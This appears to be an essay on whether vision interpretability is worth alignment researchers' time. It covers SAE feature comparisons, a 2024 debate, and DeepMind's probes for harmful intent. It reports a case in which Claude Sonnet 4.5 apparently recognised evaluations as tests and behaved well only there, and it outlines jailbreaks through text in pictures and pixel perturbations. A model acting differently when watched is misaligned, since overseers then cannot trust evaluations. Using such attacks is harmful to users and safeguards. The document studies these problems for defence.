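Researchers could measure the share of features in one network that have a close match in another, judging matches by whether the features are active at the same places in the same pictures. The share for two copies of one network would be the baseline. Suppose two copies of the supervised transformer share 60 per cent of their features, the supervised transformer and the supervised ResNet share 40 per cent, and the supervised and self-supervised transformers share 50 per cent. Changing the architecture would then lower the share by 20 percentage points, and changing the training goal would lower it by 10. After matching the features, researchers would still have to trace the curve circuits and test them with interventions.

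Mao, Xu and colleagues came closest to this design in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025). They used the same SAE recipe for CLIP's ViT-B/16, CLIP's ResNet50 and four other vision transformers, then compared the features with brain scans of eight people viewing the same photographs. For each small region of the brain, they took the feature whose activity matched it best. The average similarity was 0.233 for CLIP's transformer and 0.231 for its ResNet, while the other transformers ranged from 0.198 to 0.225.

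The two CLIP models were trained on the same data with the same objective, so architecture made almost no difference to this measure. But two sets of features can match brain activity equally well without matching each other. Choosing the best of many features also favours models with more layers or larger dictionaries, a problem Gröger and colleagues describe for layers.

The full experiment is feasible. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports on 514 models from several architectures, trained on datasets ranging from about 500 pictures to full size. A first version could use existing image networks. DINO's public models include a ResNet50 and a vision transformer of the same size as DeiT-S, both trained on ImageNet, and supervised versions of both are also public. These four models differ in some details of training, and there is only one for each combination of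 architecture and training goal. Still, a shared dictionary for them would show whether a ResNet and a transformer have more features in common than two transformers with different training goals.

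## Whether vision interpretability is worth alignment researchers' time

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. They worry most about language models, so they need a reason to spend time on CLIP or Stable Diffusion. Some of them debated whether vision interpretability is worth their time in the comments under Joseph's 13 March 2024 announcement of Prisma.

### The 2024 exchange

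Joseph had pointed out that Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, all recently released, handled images or video. Joseph expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, to do so too, and therefore called it "crucial" for safety to build up interpretability research beyond language.

A critic objected to that word. The critic wrote that studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way to diversify, but that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The critic compared it to fusion power. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but it is too early to worry that too few of them research fusion, because the main obstacle is getting it to work at all. The critic also saw no reason why a method that solved a safety problem in language models should fail on images,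 but thought somebody should check.

The critic called a method "useful" if it accomplished something specific better than existing methods, at least in a test environment. The critic thought interpretability in a broad sense often met this standard, but mechanistic interpretability almost never did. Another participant replied that the goal was to understand models, not to outperform other methods. This participant cited in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as an example of progress. The critic doubted that researchers had explained it, and the participant conceded that the explanation was incomplete.

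Joseph mostly agreed with the critic and wrote that the comment might change how Joseph presented the project. Both wanted some research on images and disagreed mainly about its urgency, so their views were closer than the analogy suggests.

A second commenter supported image research for a reason that the fusion analogy does not address. Some insights might apply to all models but be easier to discover in images, and researchers could then apply them to language models. In the analogy, this would be like building an experimental reactor first in the country where it is easiest to build. The commenter thought images might be easier because the models are small for what they do and because the right output is often known. The commenter also said that researchers who study images have to deal with concepts that have no names.

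### Small models and known outputs

The commenter gave Stable Diffusion as an example of a small model. It makes varied and convincing pictures but is tiny by the standards of language models, so someone who hopes to understand an impressive model completely would have fewer weights to explain. Its autoencoder, the part that compresses pictures and expands them again, is even smaller.

Image generators have grown since then. SDXL Turbo has 3.5 billion parameters, according to *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. FLUX has 12 billion, and according to the programmer Simon Willison, Qwen-Image had 20 billion when it came out in August 2025. Yang and colleagues traced circuits in a version of Gemma 3 with only four billion, so a researcher looking for a small but capable model can now find one among both image generators and language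 models.

Image generators have not been easy to explain either, despite their modest size. In Mazur and colleagues' attribution graphs for FLUX, known features supply less than half of the input to a typical image-stream feature. The argument from size would be stronger if someone could predict the output of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on new pictures from an explanation of it alone.

The point about known outputs is easiest to see in a network that stores a single picture. It takes a pair of coordinates and returns the colour at that place. If the picture is a red disc of radius one on a white background, the right answer is red wherever $x^2+y^2\le 1$. At (0.6, 0.6) the sum is 0.72, so the network should return red, and if it returns pink, a researcher can calculate the exact error. The commenter mentioned similar networks that store three-dimensional scenes, and image autoencoders,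 whose ideal output is the picture they received.

There is nothing so exact for text, because nobody knows the right probability of "blue" after "My favourite colour is". If a feature raises it from 0.20 to 0.23, a researcher can say that the change makes sense but not whether 0.23 is better than 0.20. Measuring the model's loss over many texts shows whether the feature helps on average, but not whether it helped in this sentence. The commenter noted that people can build autoencoders for text too, so the advantage is not unique to images. However, some image models that already interest people have it.

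Most research since 2024 has not used this advantage. It has concentrated on CLIP and on text-to-image generators, and many different pictures fit the prompt "a red car". Even the noise that a diffusion model learns to predict is a less exact target than it seems. The output that minimises the loss is an average over all the noise $\epsilon$ that could have produced the noisy picture $x_t$ at step $t$ with prompt $y$:

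$$\epsilon^*(x_t,t,y)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\epsilon\mid x_t,t,y\,].$$

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for real photographs, just as nobody can calculate the ideal probability of the next word. The argument is sound for autoencoders and stored scenes, but it gives little support to the work vision researchers have done.

### Concepts without names

The second commenter's third argument is that researchers tend to look for concepts they already have. In circuit research on language models, they usually start with a familiar concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and search for the components that compute it. In SAE research they look for "interpretable" features, which in practice often means features that match a concept people already have. The commenter coined "frobnoloid" for a kind of thing that a model recognises because doing so is useful, but that people have no word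 for. A model that predicts text better than any earlier program probably relies on many of these. They are easy to overlook in text because it already comes divided into words, but when the commenter looked at generated pictures, they saw far more structure than they could name.

Joseph went further, suggesting that vision might be the general case and language the special one, much as abstract algebra generalises ordinary algebra. Each language divides up what people perceive in a way that suits a particular culture, and a model trained without text may divide it differently. Joseph called DINO's lack of language bias "either a safety issue or a superpower, depending on the context". It could free the model from human prejudices but also make it harder to understand.

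Joseph gave two examples of a limited vocabulary. An ImageNet classifier labelled children playing with a lion as "abaya", a type of robe, perhaps because of the children's ethnicity, and a diffusion model kept adding salad to pictures of women. Joseph hoped to describe the relation between words and pictures as a continuous surface that researchers could edit to separate the two, but presented this as an intuition that still needed formalizing.

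Results from vision partly support the premise. Nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors before Schubert and colleagues described them. Zaigrajew and colleagues could automatically name very few of their SAE's features, though this was partly because of their test. But researchers have often avoided the problem by studying CLIP, whose shared space with text supplies names, or by asking a language model to label the features. The "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 are a better example, because a standard label would have been wrong and the researchers had to work out what the features do.

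To show that vision interpretability helps with language models, someone would have to develop a way to find and test features in an image model that people have no name for, then use it to discover something in a language model that a search for familiar concepts had missed.

A related argument in the alignment community is that an image generator's features are easier to relate to real things than a language model's. A researcher who finds a link between "human" and "dog" inside a language model still has to work out how that link relates to actual humans and dogs, which is difficult. An image generator has to represent shapes, surfaces and positions, so by the time a researcher finds its representation of dogs, they may already understand much of how it represents physical things. Some of the difficulty remains, because the generator learns from pictures of dogs, and many properties that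 matter to people, such as intentions, are not visible in a picture.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In 2024, the critic complained that nobody had shown mechanistic interpretability to be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for the practical task of recognising from a language model's activations that a user wants to cause harm.

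They used the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 4,046 training examples. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to count its words. Another 3,850 examples used different sources, jailbreaks and disguises to test whether a detector had learned to recognise harmful intent or just the peculiarities of its training data.

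The baseline, a linear probe that scores an activation $x$ as $w^\top x+b$, was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

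Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$. Since

$$w^\top x=w^\top\hat x+w^\top(x-\hat x),$$

this probe cannot use whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. It too did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The difficulty was therefore not only that 20 features are too few.

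The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, so the linear probe may have benefited from the SAEs' discovery. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods without SAEs. They also found that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results, although SAEs did better on some datasets.

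Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because other groups had also reported negative results, on probing, steering and removing knowledge. Their own experiment alone would not have changed their direction. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and doubted that transcoders would transform interpretability either. They listed a few "signs of life" despite the discouraging record in language, including one image application, the removal of concepts from diffusion models.

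### From reverse engineering to practical tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved, by the end of 2025, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems directly on the path to safe AGI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can carry out on current models and which resemble the problems they expect later. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

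Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Vision results mostly fit this division. Kim and colleagues' graffiti feature is a case of discovery, although they already knew the class had a misleading association. In defences against typographic attacks, where researchers know what to suppress, SAE features alone did not clearly beat a method without them. Removing styles from Stable Diffusion is an exception, because the SAE method beat the alternatives on average.

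Nanda's main example of useful work came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in 2025. The model appeared never to misbehave in tests designed to reveal misalignment. By Nanda's account, this was because it had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran:

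$$v=a(p_{\text{test}})-a(p_{\text{real}}),\qquad h'=h-\alpha v .$$

Here $h$ is the activation during the evaluation and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could try to measure its ordinary behaviour again. These measurements need controls, because a large enough change to the activations can also alter behaviour for unrelated reasons.

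This was a practical safety use of a model's internals, which the critic had asked for in 2024. It also supports the critic's distinction between interpretability in general and mechanistic interpretability, because the calculation does not explain how the model recognises a test. Nanda argued that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it.

The calculation would work just as well with images. A researcher could subtract the activations for a screenshot of an imitation website built for a test from those for a screenshot of a real one. If applying the difference removed the model's suspicion, that would be evidence for the critic's view that a method developed on text will usually carry over. Nanda's talk did not discuss image models, but the team's criteria allow a vision project that addresses such a problem, though they give less support to another catalogue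 of CLIP features.

*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging interpretability by its effect on a chosen measure. The older case for the field was that a real understanding of neural networks would be useful in ways nobody could specify beforehand. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, likewise thought that research does not need a detailed plan for improving safety, but that it helps if experiments can show whether the research is going well. Vision does reasonably well by that weaker standard, since a researcher who adds a feature to a diffusion model can see the result immediately.

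In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph was still pessimistic about prioritizing language models over other kinds and noted that FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, shared this view at the time. FAIR may have held it for reasons unrelated to alignment.

### What language-model tools miss in pictures

If the critic's main argument is right, tools for language models will work on images too. Researchers can test this directly in models that answer questions about pictures, because part of the computation takes place in a language model. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that the language model's features gradually come to represent a picture's content, most clearly in the middle and late layers. A researcher could therefore use an existing SAE for text to study what the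 model has recognised in the picture.

Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic found something similar in pictures made of text. A feature that is active on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters is also active on eyes in SVG, a code for drawing shapes, and in prose in several languages. This shows that a language model has visual concepts, but it doesn't show how the model would process a photograph, because the text pictures never pass through an image encoder.

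The language model can only work with what the encoder gives it. Rudman's *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes models that answer questions about pictures as "shape-blind", because their encoders place geometrically different shapes in the same regions of their activation space. The models almost always failed to count the sides of abstract shapes. If the encoder has merged two shapes, an SAE for the language model cannot show how. Yang and colleagues suspected a similar cause when Gemma counted five fingers on a hand with six.

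Rudman also names a possible obstacle of the kind the critic wanted someone to look for. Rudman argues that researchers have studied these models less than language models because they lacked good ways to corrupt an image for causal experiments. The problem looks solvable, because Rudman's talk presents one such method, NOTICE, and other groups erase objects or edit single attributes. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) still found a substantial gap between what researchers understand about language models and what they understand about models that also handle images. The gap could exist because images are difficult, or because few people have worked on them.

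### Attacks through images, medical scans and robots

A model that accepts pictures gives people another way around its safeguards. A request the model would refuse in text may succeed when written in a picture. An attacker may also alter a picture's pixels in ways a person would hardly notice. Because pixels vary continuously, an attacker with access to the model's weights can use gradients to search for such changes, which is harder with words.

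Some people already use vision tools on such problems. *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), a blog post by a contributor to the Prisma toolkit, mentions using it to investigate adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. That shows the software is convenient for such research, but meeting the critic's standard would take a defence that beats simpler ones. In CLIP, ordinary software that blurs written words protected the model better than switching off the attention heads that carry information about them.

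Researchers could run a good test with a linear probe like Smith and colleagues'. They would train it on harmful requests in text, then apply it to the same requests written in pictures, and then to pictures with altered pixels. If the probe worked in the layers where text and images share features, companies could monitor images with little extra research. If it failed, researchers would have found a safety problem that work on text alone does not solve, and tracing the failure through the image encoder would be a clear task for vision interpretability. The baselines should include a probe trained on pictures, since that might solve the problem without further analysis.

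In medicine, the most obvious use of vision interpretability is to find misleading associations a model has learned. An X-ray classifier might rely on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, and finding this before doctors use the classifier could prevent wrong diagnoses. Similar checks could matter for models that control robots from camera images, because a robot that misreads a scene may injure someone.

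These are good reasons to study image models, but mostly for hospitals and manufacturers, because they concern mistakes about what a picture shows. Alignment researchers worry more about a capable model that understands its situation and still acts against people's wishes, for example by behaving well only during tests. Such a model may detect from a picture that it is being tested, but how it then behaves probably depends on the parts it also uses for text.

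### Whether lessons have carried back to language

The second commenter's argument has one excellent precedent in the circuits research on InceptionV1, which came before the work on language models. Since 2023, methods have mostly moved from language models to vision models.

Registers are the most successful product of recent vision interpretability work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by Christopher Potts, includes them in a list of interpretability findings that led to better models. However, the improvement Potts credits to registers is in vision transformers. Language models also have high-norm tokens, but this parallel is not evidence that one field learned from the other.

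Matryoshka SAEs are a less certain case. Smith and colleagues called them a recent reason for optimism because they reduce some known faults of SAEs, and Zaigrajew and colleagues developed a version for CLIP. But Smith and colleagues do not credit the idea to vision research, so the two fields may have used the same idea at about the same time.

The work on curve detectors comes closer to what the commenter had in mind. An image network helped clarify a possible fault in SAEs, which language researchers use every day: an SAE may split one continuous property into many features. Michaud and colleagues' comparison with Gemma 2 did not settle whether this matters much in that model or produce a better method for language models.

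The record since 2023 therefore gives the argument only weak support. It is too early to reject the argument, though, because ideas from InceptionV1 also took several years to become standard tools for language models. The blocks of directions that Fel and colleagues used for curves would be a good candidate to try next on language models. Researchers could test whether such blocks detect harmful intent better than an SAE, or even as well as a linear probe.
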